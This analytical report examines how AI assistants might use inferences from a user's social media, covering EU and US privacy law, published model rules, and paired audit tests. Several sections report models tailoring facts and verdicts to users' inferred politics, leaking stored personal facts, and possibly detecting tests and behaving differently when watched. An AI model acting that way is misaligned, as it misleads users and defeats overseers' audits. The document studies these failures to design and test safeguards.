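European authorities have so far concentrated on other problems with these assistants. Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Commission has opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's deployment. The investigation began in January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of real people. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of public posts to train Grok. In a fast-track case a month later, a court in Cologne, Germany, refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public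 posts. The Irish and German cases concern training, so they don't settle whether an assistant may use Dana's posts to answer Dana.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. Operating a system could include personalizing its answers.

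The member states' governments explicitly opposed the new article in their April draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October they had reversed their position, and the text they agreed includes a version of the article. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could now use personal data for AI with "virtually no restrictions".

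That probably overstates the effect on inferred politics. A legitimate interest gives a company a ground for processing ordinary data, but processing special-category data also requires an exception to a separate ban. The Commission also proposed a new exception to that ban, but ztfr.eu describes it as covering sensitive data that ends up in training sets, which is different from setting out to infer Dana's views. The change to legitimate interest would matter more for inferences about her money troubles, because it would make it harder to argue that her interests outweigh the company's.

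None of this is law yet. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data and that final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October.

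### Public information in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR, but about twenty states have general privacy laws. Most of these exempt publicly available information. Virginia's law, for example, exempts information that a business reasonably believes the consumer has made available to the general public. It also exempts information that came from someone the consumer told, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. This second exemption could cover much of what relatives and friends post.

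Such exemptions exist partly because of the First Amendment, since a law against using published information may restrict speech. The exemptions don't cover activity that only the platform can see, such as Dana's viewing history. It is less clear whether they cover a conclusion drawn from public data, such as "supports gun rights".

California's law is the clearest on inferred traits. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In March 2022, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in Opinion No. 20-303 that people's right to know what a business holds about them covers inferences the business generated itself, even if it drew them from public information that it wouldn't have to disclose. The business may withhold trade secrets such as its algorithm,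 but it must generally disclose the inferences.

Dana could demand to see the label "financially stretched" but perhaps not the public likes behind it, even though she would need them to dispute the label.

Courts can give the opinion weight but don't have to follow it. It was written when California's exemption covered only government records. Since January 2023 the exemption has included information that consumers make public, so a company could argue that the opinion's reasoning doesn't apply to social media. That argument seems weak, because the provision on inferences is still in the law.

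Knowing about an inference doesn't let Dana stop it. Californians can ask a business to delete information it collected from them, but this right may not cover conclusions the business reached itself. California also gives people extra control over sensitive information, but its definition doesn't include political opinions. Colorado goes further than most states by regulating "sensitive data inferences", for which companies generally need consent. These include inferences about health, religion and sexual orientation, but not politics.

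### Lawful but contested

In most of the United States, a company can probably infer Dana's politics from the accounts she follows and use that inference to shape its answers, as long as it doesn't mislead her about doing so. In Europe, it would probably need her explicit consent, but it could try to justify inferring her income without consent.

Even European law mainly regulates whether a company may make an inference, and much less how an assistant may use it afterwards. If Dana agreed to let an assistant use her political views, it could give her a more sceptical account of the evidence on gun laws than it gives her neighbour. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly, and a lawyer could argue that slanting a factual answer is unfair. But none of the three judgments requires an assistant to give two people the same answer to the same factual question.

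## How a rule of restraint could be written

European and American law mostly lets the company that runs an assistant decide what its answers say. Whether Dana and her neighbour get the same account of a gun law therefore depends mainly on the rules developers write for their models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules for ChatGPT and Claude, but those rules don't cover Grok, Meta AI or Muse. Published accounts of Muse's instructions suggest that Meta mostly encourages it to draw conclusions about people, but warns it not to invent details.

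### What OpenAI lets personalization change

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) states that personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline".

Each principle in the Spec has one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Nobody can override a root principle in a conversation. A user-level principle is a default that a user or developer can change, but only by asking explicitly. Hints can override a guideline, and OpenAI counts "user history" as a hint. So what a model has learned about Dana may change how it applies a guideline, but a higher-level principle requires an explicit instruction to change, if it can be changed at all.

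| Principle in the October 2025 Spec | Level | Could a guess about Dana change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases | Root | No |
| Don't help anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or groups | Root | No |
| Don't change a stance just to agree with the user | User | No, only an explicit instruction |
| Present information from an objective point of view | User | No, only an explicit instruction |
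| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Yes |
| Ask when the user's intent or circumstances are unclear | Guideline | Yes |

The first four rows would protect Dana fairly well if models followed them. The fifth is a weak point. A model that infers from Dana's history that she likes blunt answers may leave out caveats. That is fine for a question about pasta, but if she asks about a gun law and the studies are weak and disagree with each other, the caveats are most of what she needs to know. A separate user-level principle against misleading people limits how much a model can omit, though the limit is unclear.

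OpenAI encourages companies that build products on its models to accept the same limit on personalization, but it doesn't require them to, so the limit may not prevent the loan pitch to Dana. In one of the Spec's examples, someone considering a paid ChatGPT plan mentions that money is tight, and the model should reply that the free plan may be enough. A fair adviser would treat Dana similarly, but the person in the example volunteered the information, and the principle behind the example covers only the pursuit of revenue for OpenAI or other AI providers, not for a payday lender. An objection to the loan pitch would have to rest on OpenAI's broader promise not to allow manipulation.

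Under the Spec's privacy principle, models should refuse requests for private information about people, even when the information is online. This might have kept a chatbot from naming the child in Kalie Robins's video, but it doesn't cover what a model infers about the person it is talking to.

### When the model has guessed the user's politics

Timoneda observes that the OpenAI and Anthropic documents he examined don't say how to treat a user whose politics the system has inferred. The October 2025 passages on sycophancy and fairness support this. OpenAI tells its models that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that they shouldn't change their stance to match one the user has stated. This doesn't cover Dana, who states nothing about guns and phrases her question like anyone else. The fairness principle is closer to her case, with an example in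 which identical proofs by Mike and Maria must get the same score. A person would see at once that the accounts Dana follows are as irrelevant to the research on a gun law as the names are to the proofs, but neither passage includes a case like hers.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform that understanding, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists new guidance on memory and personalization but doesn't mention politics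 or inferred traits.

The gap may therefore be smaller than it was, but better guidance on reading a user's intentions wouldn't close it. A model can answer Dana's question better if it infers that she wants a short summary, but inferring that she hopes the law failed gives it no evidence about the law. A good rule has to distinguish between these two kinds of inference.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Dana's loan would be a more useful example, because the guess about her money is plausible and relevant but unconfirmed.

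Even a perfectly written clause would only describe how a model is meant to behave, and the model might not follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models in use don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Firm rules or good judgment

Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. It generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, because rules can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. It thinks firm rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictability is critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

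None of Anthropic's criteria for a firm rule seems to apply to Dana's training plan. A model can judge whether last month's race matters, and she can correct it. In the gun law case, there is good evidence that models' judgment isn't robust, since several models in the experiments moved towards whatever view the user held. In the loan case, the problem is incentives, because a company that earns commission has a reason to conclude that every borrower would benefit. These criteria therefore support a reasonable case for a firm rule about what an answer says, while leaving the model to judge how to say it.

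### Five simple rules and what each gives up

Under a **no-use rule**, the assistant never uses anything from Dana's social media accounts. Outsiders could check whether the assistant follows this rule more easily than they could for any other. Dana would lose little if she were willing to type a few sentences about her running. People who don't know which facts matter, or are too embarrassed to mention them, would lose more. The rule also would not prevent flattery based on what a user says in the chat.

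**Use only after opt-in.** This rule respects Dana's choice but doesn't limit how the assistant uses its inferences once she opts in. She might turn on personalization for her training plan and also get a slanted answer about gun laws. Separate permissions for separate purposes would help, but they would add more menus that few people will read.

A **stated-facts rule** would let the assistant use what Dana has said but not what a system has concluded about her. It is hard to decide what counts as saying something. Dana told her followers about the race but never told the assistant. If public posts count, so does a joke from 2019 about being broke. The rule also fails to stop an assistant from tailoring its answers to agree with the user. The simulated users in Timoneda's experiment stated their opinions openly, and some systems adjusted their answers to match.

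A rule could bar assistants from using sensitive traits, but somebody would have to list those traits. Debt is in neither Europe's special categories of personal data nor Meta's list of topics it keeps out of advertising. A longer list would protect more people but would also exclude more facts that they want an assistant to use. For example, if an assistant ignored Dana's knee injury because injuries are health data, its training plan could hurt her.

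**The assistant could disclose whenever it uses a trait.** If it tells Dana why it opened with a warning, she can correct the guess. The October 2025 Spec supports something similar, since models following it should be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. But a notice doesn't make an answer less slanted, and people will stop reading notices that appear under every reply. A model may also be unable to identify which line of a user profile influenced its wording. The product could more reliably list what it placed in the context, but that list would show Dana only what might have affected the answer.

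### The invariance rule

A sixth rule allows style to vary but not substance. Stated precisely: *for a fixed question, the facts, the weight of evidence and the verdict stay the same across users, unless a difference in their circumstances is itself relevant to the question.*

Let S(q, u) be the substance of the answer that user u gets to question q, and let R(q, u) be the circumstances of that user that are relevant to q. For any two users u and v, the rule is:

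if R(q, u) = R(q, v), then S(q, u) = S(q, v)

Most of the work lies in defining the terms.

*A fixed question* means that Dana can still ask for a one-sided answer. Asking for the best case against the gun law is different from asking what the law did. The October 2025 Spec tells models to fulfil most requests for one-sided answers, but Dana doesn't make such a request by following particular accounts.

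The word *facts* has to cover the choice of facts, because two answers made entirely of true statements can leave opposite impressions. A short answer may omit sample sizes, but it may not omit the best study to spare a particular user a result she would dislike.

*Weight of evidence* covers the difference between "the law reduced deaths" and "the law may have reduced deaths".

Under this rule, declining to give a verdict counts as a *verdict*. Claude broke the rule in Timoneda's experiment by taking a position on abortion far more often with strongly conservative users than with anyone else.

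A circumstance is *relevant* if it changes the right answer for the user, regardless of what she would like to hear. One way to check is to write the reason into the answer. "Because you hurt your knee in May, this plan has no hill sprints" makes sense, but "Because you follow gun-rights accounts, the studies look weaker" does not.

Everything else can vary, including vocabulary, length, tone and examples. In one of OpenAI's examples from October 2025, a shop gives its assistant a file of a customer's communication preferences and tells it to adapt its style but ignore anything that would affect the substance. The file asks for a thank-you at the end of each reply and for free shipping on demand. The assistant should thank the customer but still charge for shipping.

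An assistant could praise everybody's poems, or give everybody the same biased account of a gun law, and still satisfy the invariance rule, so assistants also need separate rules on accuracy and flattery. The invariance rule also does little to protect privacy, because the words "financially stretched" could stay in Dana's user profile and affect the tone of every reply.

| Rule | Training plan | Gun law | Loan |
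|---|---|---|---|
| No use | Ignores her posts and asks about her running | Ignores her follows | Ignores her likes |
| Opt-in | Uses her races if she has opted in | May follow her politics once she has opted in | May act on the guess about her money once she has opted in |
| Stated facts only | Uses races she has posted about | Ignores her follows, but may use a view she has posted | Ignores her likes |
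| No sensitive traits | Uses her races but not her injury | Ignores her politics | Depends on whether the list includes debt |
| Disclosure | Uses her races and tells her so | May follow her politics if it tells her | May warn her if it explains why |
| Invariance | Uses her races and injury, which are relevant | Same facts, weight and verdict | May use her finances, which are relevant, even if it has only guessed them |

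No single row handles all three questions well. The invariance rule comes closest, but it doesn't say how sure the assistant has to be about a relevant circumstance. A combined rule could read:

1. Change the substance of an answer only for a circumstance that changes the right answer for this user.
2. If that circumstance is a guess and a mistake would matter, ask her about it or tell her what the answer assumes.
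3. Never use information about her to favour someone else's interests over hers.

Under this rule, the assistant builds Dana's training plan around her races, gives her the same account of the gun law as it gives her neighbour, and answers her question about the loan plainly, asking how she plans to repay it.

### Questions of value

Some questions have no neutral answer. A description of an immigration bill, for example, has to put either border security or the treatment of migrants first. The invariance rule is useful here because it requires only that the assistant use the same order for everyone, which people can check even if they never agree on which order is fairest.

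The October 2025 Spec tells models to present arguments, laws and cultural perspectives on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a side. It makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which models should plainly call wrong. A company could choose a different policy and still satisfy the invariance rule, as long as Dana's politics didn't determine which policy she got.

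Personal decisions are different, because the user's values count as relevant circumstances. Whether Dana should go back to church or have another child depends on what she cares about, so the same answer won't suit everyone. The assistant should still ask about her values, since a value guessed from the accounts she follows is likely to be a stereotype.

Questions about voting can be of either kind. The assistant needs to know Dana's views if she asks which candidate is closest to them, but not if she asks which candidate has the better record on jobs. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its example of a request for political persuasion. A 41-year-old father interested in AI policy says which candidate he favours and asks the model to change his mind. The model may point him to AI policy and to issues that affect parents, but its persuasive arguments should be general. If models tailored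 them, anyone could get arguments designed for a particular person by pretending to be that person.

The line isn't entirely sharp, because choosing topics is already a form of selection. That selection seems acceptable here because the man named his interests himself and can see how they shaped the reply.

### Wrong guesses

The invariance rule limits the damage from a wrong guess about politics. If Dana follows gun-rights accounts because she writes about them for a newspaper, an assistant that misjudges her politics as a result can change only the style of its answer. Style can still cause offence, for example if a doctor who posts in her third language gets medical answers written as if for a child.

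Wrong guesses about relevant circumstances can do more harm, and the assistant has to decide when to ask. Let p be the probability that a guess is right, H the harm if it is wrong, and c the cost to the user of answering a question. Guessing costs (1 − p) × H on average, so asking is better whenever:

(1 − p) × H > c

Suppose a training plan that overestimates Dana's fitness would be 20 times as bad for her as answering one more question. The assistant should then guess only if it is more than 95% sure, so an inference with an 85% chance of being right isn't enough. If a mistake were only twice as bad as a question, anything above 50% would be enough. In one of the Spec's examples, where a mistake would also do little harm, a user asks for the Giants' roster, which could mean any of several teams. The model may assume the user means the San Francisco baseball team if its memory records that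 the user is a fan.

The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure H precisely. The formula mainly shows why it would be a mistake to use the same confidence threshold for every inference.

### Estimating age and noticing a crisis

A total ban on inference would also prevent some uses that most people want. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI describes safeguards for subjects such as self-harm, sexualized roleplay and disordered eating. A model can't apply them without some idea of the user's age, and teenagers have reasons to lie about it. The Hans India's *OpenAI Revises Model Spec to Put Teen Safety First on ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI was in the early stages of deploying age-prediction software. Anthropic, which doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, was also working on a way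 to detect underage users, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT*.

Such software will misjudge many adults. If one user in ten is under 18, and the software is right about 90% of teenagers and 90% of adults, half of the people it flags will be adults. That may be tolerable if the result is a more cautious conversation and the mistake is easy to correct, but much less so if the software closes their accounts.

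The Hans India also reports that OpenAI planned to reduce excessive flattery and agreement in conversations with teenagers. There seems to be no good reason to treat adults differently.

Noticing a crisis also depends on inference. In an example from the October 2025 Spec, a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the possible risk of suicide rather than list hardware stores. The user hasn't mentioned suicide, so a rule that strictly limited the model to stated facts would produce the worse answer. The invariance rule allows the better one, because a danger to someone's life is relevant to almost any question.

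However, that user typed everything in the conversation, and searching public posts for signs of distress would go much further. Suppose Dana posts "I can't do this any more" and the next morning asks how many painkillers she can safely take. A friend who knew about both might worry. But marathon runners also write things like that after a bad long run. And people who expect software to check their posts for despair may stop posting honestly when they need help.

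A cautious exception would let the assistant act on signs of danger in the conversation, or in posts it already has for another reason, but not search for such signs. It would also bar the assistant from saving its conclusion to Dana's permanent user profile or sharing it with anyone selling anything.

The exception should cover a short, closed list of dangers, because almost any influence can be described as protection. A company could call it protection to give the warning about Dana's loan or to shield a conservative user from an unwelcome study.

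### Where a company can enforce the rule

A rule can take effect at five points between Dana's posts and the answer she reads.

- **Data access.** The company doesn't give the assistant her likes at all.
- **Profile writing.** The software that summarizes her leaves out some kinds of trait or records the evidence for them, such as "liked several posts from a debt-advice charity". This achieves little if her raw posts also go into the context.
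- **The prompt.** The system prompt tells the model which facts to use for which questions. A company can change this in minutes.
- **Training.** Developers reward the model for giving the same substance to users with different profiles. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude itself uses it to create training material.
- **The output check.** A second model inspects the answer before Dana sees it. It can't detect a slant from one answer in which every sentence is true, so the system also has to write a version without her profile and compare the two. This roughly doubles the cost of a reply.

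Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of this process, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a behaviour. Behaviour can differ even between one company's products. On the day it published the latest Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies less flattering on its free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans, according to release notes collected by Releasebot.

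Withholding information from a model is a much stronger measure than telling the model to ignore it. If Dana and her neighbour type the same question and the context contains nothing else about either of them, the model has no basis for treating them differently, although its answers may still vary by chance. If the context contains "supports gun rights" followed by an instruction to disregard it, the model still reads the phrase, and whether it follows the instruction depends on how well it was trained to do so. In the experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini with an instruction of this kind scored less than half as high for resisting sycophancy as it did with no personal information.

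OpenAI's principle on untrusted data doesn't solve this problem. Under the October 2025 Spec, text that a tool retrieves, which could include someone's posts, has no authority by default, and the model should treat it as information. This would stop a post that said "always agree with me" from working as a command, but the post could still influence the model's answer as information.

Withholding Dana's data has limits too, because her politics may still show in her choice of words or in something she said ten minutes earlier. A complete block would also keep the assistant from using her races in her training plan. A better design might use a small separate program to read each question and fetch only the facts needed to answer it, such as her races and injuries for the training plan and nothing for the question about the gun law. The program would sometimes fetch the wrong facts or miss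 relevant ones, but it could keep a record of what it fetched, which Dana or an auditor could inspect.

This kind of gate would miss a crisis, because a question about painkillers would not cause it to fetch last night's post. A separate detector could look for danger in the information the assistant already holds and pass on only an instruction to take extra care. In Dana's case, the model writing the reply would receive that instruction but not the post. OpenAI has used something comparable within conversations. Its release notes for October 2025 describe a router that sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to models better able to handle them.

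## How restraint could be tested

If Dana's assistant follows the invariance rule, it should give her the same facts and verdict about a gun law as it gives a stranger, and outsiders can check whether it does. Researchers have already used written profiles and stored chats to run paired tests, in which only the information about the user changes. They could adapt the method to social media accounts.

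### Building a paired test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant adjusts its answers about gun laws to suit Dana. The auditor first writes a set of questions and records what a good answer to each would contain. Some questions should include a mistake for the assistant to correct, such as the assumption that a law had no effect when the best studies found that it did. The auditor then prepares four versions of what the assistant sees.

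| Version | What the assistant sees besides the question |
|---|---|
| No footprint | Nothing |
| Matched | Dana's posts, follows and likes |
| Mismatched | A footprint of similar length from someone whose activity has nothing to do with guns |
| Opposite | Dana's footprint with the gun-rights accounts replaced by gun-control accounts |

The tester asks every question under every version, each time in a new conversation, and repeats the whole set because answers vary by chance. A grader then scores each answer without seeing which version produced it.

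Comparing the matched version with the no-footprint version shows the total effect of Dana's data. If the mismatched version has the same effect, the model is probably reacting to having any footprint at all. Comparing the matched and opposite versions tests the invariance rule most directly, because only the political signal differs. A model that became vaguer whenever it had more to read would change its answers in the first comparison but could still pass the matched-opposite test.

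Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared using no profile, the user's own profile and a stranger's profile. Wang and colleagues reversed the preferences in users' profiles, which is close to the opposite version.

The auditor also has to decide beforehand which circumstances are relevant to each question, since two users who ask for a training plan may want different ones.

### Five things to measure

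The change in inappropriate agreement is the simplest measure. If A is the rate of inappropriate agreement, then:

change = A(matched) − A(no footprint)

If the assistant lets 80 of 400 mistakes pass when given no footprint and 108 of 400 when given Dana's, the rate rises from 20% to 27%, an increase of 7 percentage points.

Many slanted answers contain no such mistake, so the auditor also needs the slope of the assistant's stance against the user's leaning. She might score each answer from 0 (the law did nothing) to 10 (it prevented many deaths), and use footprints from five groups of users, numbered from −2 for the strongest supporters of gun rights to +2 for the strongest supporters of gun control. Suppose the average answers are 4.0, 4.6, 5.0, 5.4 and 6.0. Because the five group numbers average zero, the slope is the sum of each number times its score, divided by the sum of the squared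 numbers:

(−2 × 4.0 − 1 × 4.6 + 0 × 5.0 + 1 × 5.4 + 2 × 6.0) ÷ (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 0.48

The rule requires a slope of zero. A slope of 0.48 means an estimated gap of about 1.9 points between the two ends. The auditor should also publish the group averages, because a system can accommodate one side much more than the other, as Grok 4.3 did on abortion.

The slope leaves out replies that take no position, so refusals need their own measure:

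refusal gap = refusal rate for one group − refusal rate for another

In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Claude took a position far more often with strongly conservative users than with anyone else, so it would have shown a gap of at least 30 points.

The fourth measure is how often the assistant brings up an inferred trait unprompted:

mention rate = replies that mention a trait the user didn't raise and the question didn't need ÷ all replies

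If 12 of 400 replies to general questions about interest rates mention Dana's money troubles, the mention rate is 3%. A mention rate of zero wouldn't show that the system isn't using what it inferred, since a trait can influence an answer without appearing in it.

An assistant that ignored everything about Dana could get a perfect score on all four measures, so the test also needs questions that her footprint should help with, such as the request for a training plan. Let U be the share of these that the assistant answers well:

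helpfulness kept = [U(restrained) − U(no footprint)] ÷ [U(unrestrained) − U(no footprint)]

Suppose the assistant writes a good plan 40% of the time without the user's social media footprint, 80% with unrestricted use of the footprint, and 70% under the new rule. Under the rule, the assistant keeps 30 of the 40 percentage points that the footprint added, or 75% of the improvement. If the footprint added nothing, the measure is meaningless and the company has little reason to use the data.

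### How many questions it takes

A rise from 20% to 27% is about the size of the average effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, so a test ought to be able to detect it. Auditors conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as 80% power. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of questions in each condition:

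n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.73] ÷ (0.27 − 0.20)² ≈ 570

That number applies if each condition uses different questions. Asking the same questions in both conditions usually requires fewer, because much of the variation comes from the questions. Some mistakes mislead a model nearly every time and others almost never do, and a paired comparison cancels out these differences.

The saving depends on how many replies change. Suppose the footprint makes the reply worse on 10% of the questions and better on 3%, which is again a net rise of seven points. Then:

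n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 + 0.03 − 0.07²] ÷ 0.07² ≈ 200

If two answers to the same question were no more alike than answers to different questions, the formula would give 570 again, and pairing would not reduce the required sample size.

It takes more questions to show that an assistant passes than to catch a large failure. Suppose 200 questions produce no net change, with 5% of replies getting worse and 5% better. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −4.4 to +4.4 points, so the result would not rule out a real rise of four points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 960 questions. An auditor should therefore say in advance how large a difference she would tolerate, instead of treating "not statistically significant" as a pass.

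Repeating one question doesn't solve this problem, because asking about the same gun law 570 times would give a precise answer about that law but very little information about other topics.

### Tests that already exist

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test items built from long conversations involving 20 people. It tests three kinds of over-personalization: irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. In an irrelevance item, a keen cook might ask how HTTP differs from HTTPS, which gives the assistant no reason to mention food. Some of these questions look related to the user's interests but aren't. Sycophancy items contain a factual error, a memory of something that never happened, or a moral dilemma in which the user wants support. About half of the 1,700 items test repetition by asking different questions about a related interest and measuring how similar the replies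 are.

Six models scored between 26% and 61% lower with a memory system than without one. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing about the user can't bring up irrelevant personal details, so it scores almost 100 on avoiding irrelevance without exercising any restraint. The items with factual errors are a fairer comparison, since a model can agree with an error whether or not it has a memory. On those items, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system.

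*PersistBench* guards better against models that ignore the user. It contains 200 items where a memory from one part of life might intrude on another, 200 where a stored belief might lead the model to agree too readily (sycophancy), and 100 where the model should use a memory. The median failure rates across 18 models were 53%, 98% and 16.5%, respectively. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two sets, 4% and 59%, but failed to make full use of relevant memories 23% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to do so only 2% of the time, but it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy items.

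These rates don't estimate how often users get bad answers, because the researchers used a search program to find items that made models fail and counted an item as failed if any one of three replies did. A model that failed half the time on each attempt would get a reported rate of 87.5% if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.5³). The researchers also swapped memories between items where one might intrude on another. Failures fell by a factor of two to twelve, which is good evidence that the content of the original memories was responsible.

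*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a memory changes a correct answer by comparing answers to factual questions with and without a memory that points to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers 24.3% of the time without the memory and 52.3% with it.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, count only questions that a model gets right when it knows nothing about the user:

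sycophancy = correct answers that switch to the user's wrong answer ÷ all initially correct answers

One experiment compared giving a model the user's full earlier conversation with giving it notes that a memory system had extracted from that conversation. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time with the conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, a commercial memory product. On science and medicine, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%. The notes tended to include the user's mistaken claim but omit the assistant's correction. Dana's profile could similarly include a post she had shared but omit her comment disagreeing with it.

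An assistant can also misuse what it knows when it writes to other people for the user. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) used contextual integrity to test for this in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each, then asked models to write messages to recipients such as doctors, employers and landlords. Each fact could be necessary for one message and inappropriate for another. If Dana's assistant wrote to her landlord about a broken boiler, it would have no reason to mention that she was short of money.

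The test measures completeness, the share of necessary facts that the model includes, and violations, the share of facts that it ever reveals where it shouldn't. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. Repetition increases violations because a fact with a 5% chance of leaking in each message has a 23% chance of leaking at least once in five (1 − 0.95⁵). GPT-4o had the fewest violations of the models tested, at 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, at 44%.

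GPT-5 also decided which facts were appropriate. It answered as people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on. The test therefore covers fairly clear violations and leaves out disputed cases like the loan.

### Reading the model's picture of its user

All of these tests rely on a system's answers. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also try to detect what it has inferred about the user.

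Early work of this kind used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used them on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracy between 91% and 98%. They took this as evidence that the model builds a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined the result and found that the wording of the conversations predicted each trait almost as well without a language model. The model may still have such a picture, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that it does.

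A stronger test changes the model's supposed picture of the user and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. Holmov, Huang and colleagues did this with three small open models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026). They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, then learned to compress whatever produced its answers into 128 numbers. When they fed those numbers into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation, it gave similar answers about the user.

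The researchers could then edit the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit aimed at one trait changed the model's answer about that trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel. Changing the user's inferred intentions also changed whether the model refused the same harmful request.

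With this method, an auditor could compare a model that infers Dana is conservative with one that infers she is liberal, without changing the text. But in Llama, the edits also changed other traits 37% of the time, so a different answer about gun laws might come from a change in Dana's inferred age. And the method requires full access to the model, which for most commercial assistants only the company that built it has.

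Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements about users worked poorly on natural conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on the statements and about 0.4 on the conversations. An audit that used only explicit statements such as "I am a conservative" could therefore miss what a model infers from ordinary posts.

### What can make a test misleading

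A language model usually grades the answers, because nobody has time to read tens of thousands of them. If its errors are random, they make a real effect look smaller. A grader that catches 90% of bad answers and clears 90% of good ones would report a true rise of 7 points as 5.6:

(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) × 7 = 5.6

Errors that depend on the version of the footprint are more serious. A grader might mistake conservative vocabulary for a conservative verdict, so its scores would show a slope where only the style had changed. Having people grade a sample helps, but the method matters. In Wang and colleagues' study, six people reviewed the automated grader's scores and explanations and judged 85% of the sycophancy scores sound. People may be more likely to accept a score they are shown than to give the same score themselves. The Meta study's check was stricter because three researchers labeled answers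 independently before discussing their disagreements.

Testing with invented users is another problem. In a study by Bensal and colleagues, 96% of real chats were rated very realistic by at least one of four raters, compared with only 38% of invented science chats. Traits also tend to be clearer in invented profiles than in a real footprint, so tests with invented profiles would probably overstate the effect of a thin footprint. These tests would also miss the harm done by wrong guesses, because the traits in an invented profile are true of its user by definition.

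Many researchers test models through developers' interfaces, which don't include a product's own personalization. A good result there is weak evidence of how Grok behaves inside X, where the company decides what to retrieve and how to present it. *PersistBench* came somewhat closer to real use by basing its instructions on a system prompt extracted from a commercial assistant.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for internal signals that distinguish test text from ordinary use. Pairing doesn't remove this risk, because a model that detected the test could give Dana and her opposite the same neutral answers, then go back to tailoring its answers for real users. Questions that real people have typed, mixed in with ordinary requests, would be harder to recognise as a test than a list of 200 messages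 about gun laws.

A result also applies only to the version tested. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that extra training that looks harmless can damage a model's ability to judge which stored facts belong in a message. An update meant to make an assistant friendlier could therefore cause the assistant to break a rule it used to follow. Auditors need to repeat the test after each release, keep the transcripts in case the old version becomes unavailable, and withhold some questions so that developers can't train on all of them.

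### What an outside auditor would need

A convincing audit of a deployed assistant would have to use real accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) points out that real users behave realistically, but an auditor can't change their age or politics to see what happens. She can change whatever she likes on accounts she runs herself, but the paper notes that these often behave like crude scripts.

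In one study, language models ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. The accounts had 14 personalities. Accounts with the same personality had the same instructions for reacting to posts, and some of them differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. On average, changing these signals made little difference to the posts X recommended, but it had noticeable effects for some personalities, and these went in different directions. An audit of an assistant could similarly find no average effect even if some groups of users got slanted answers.

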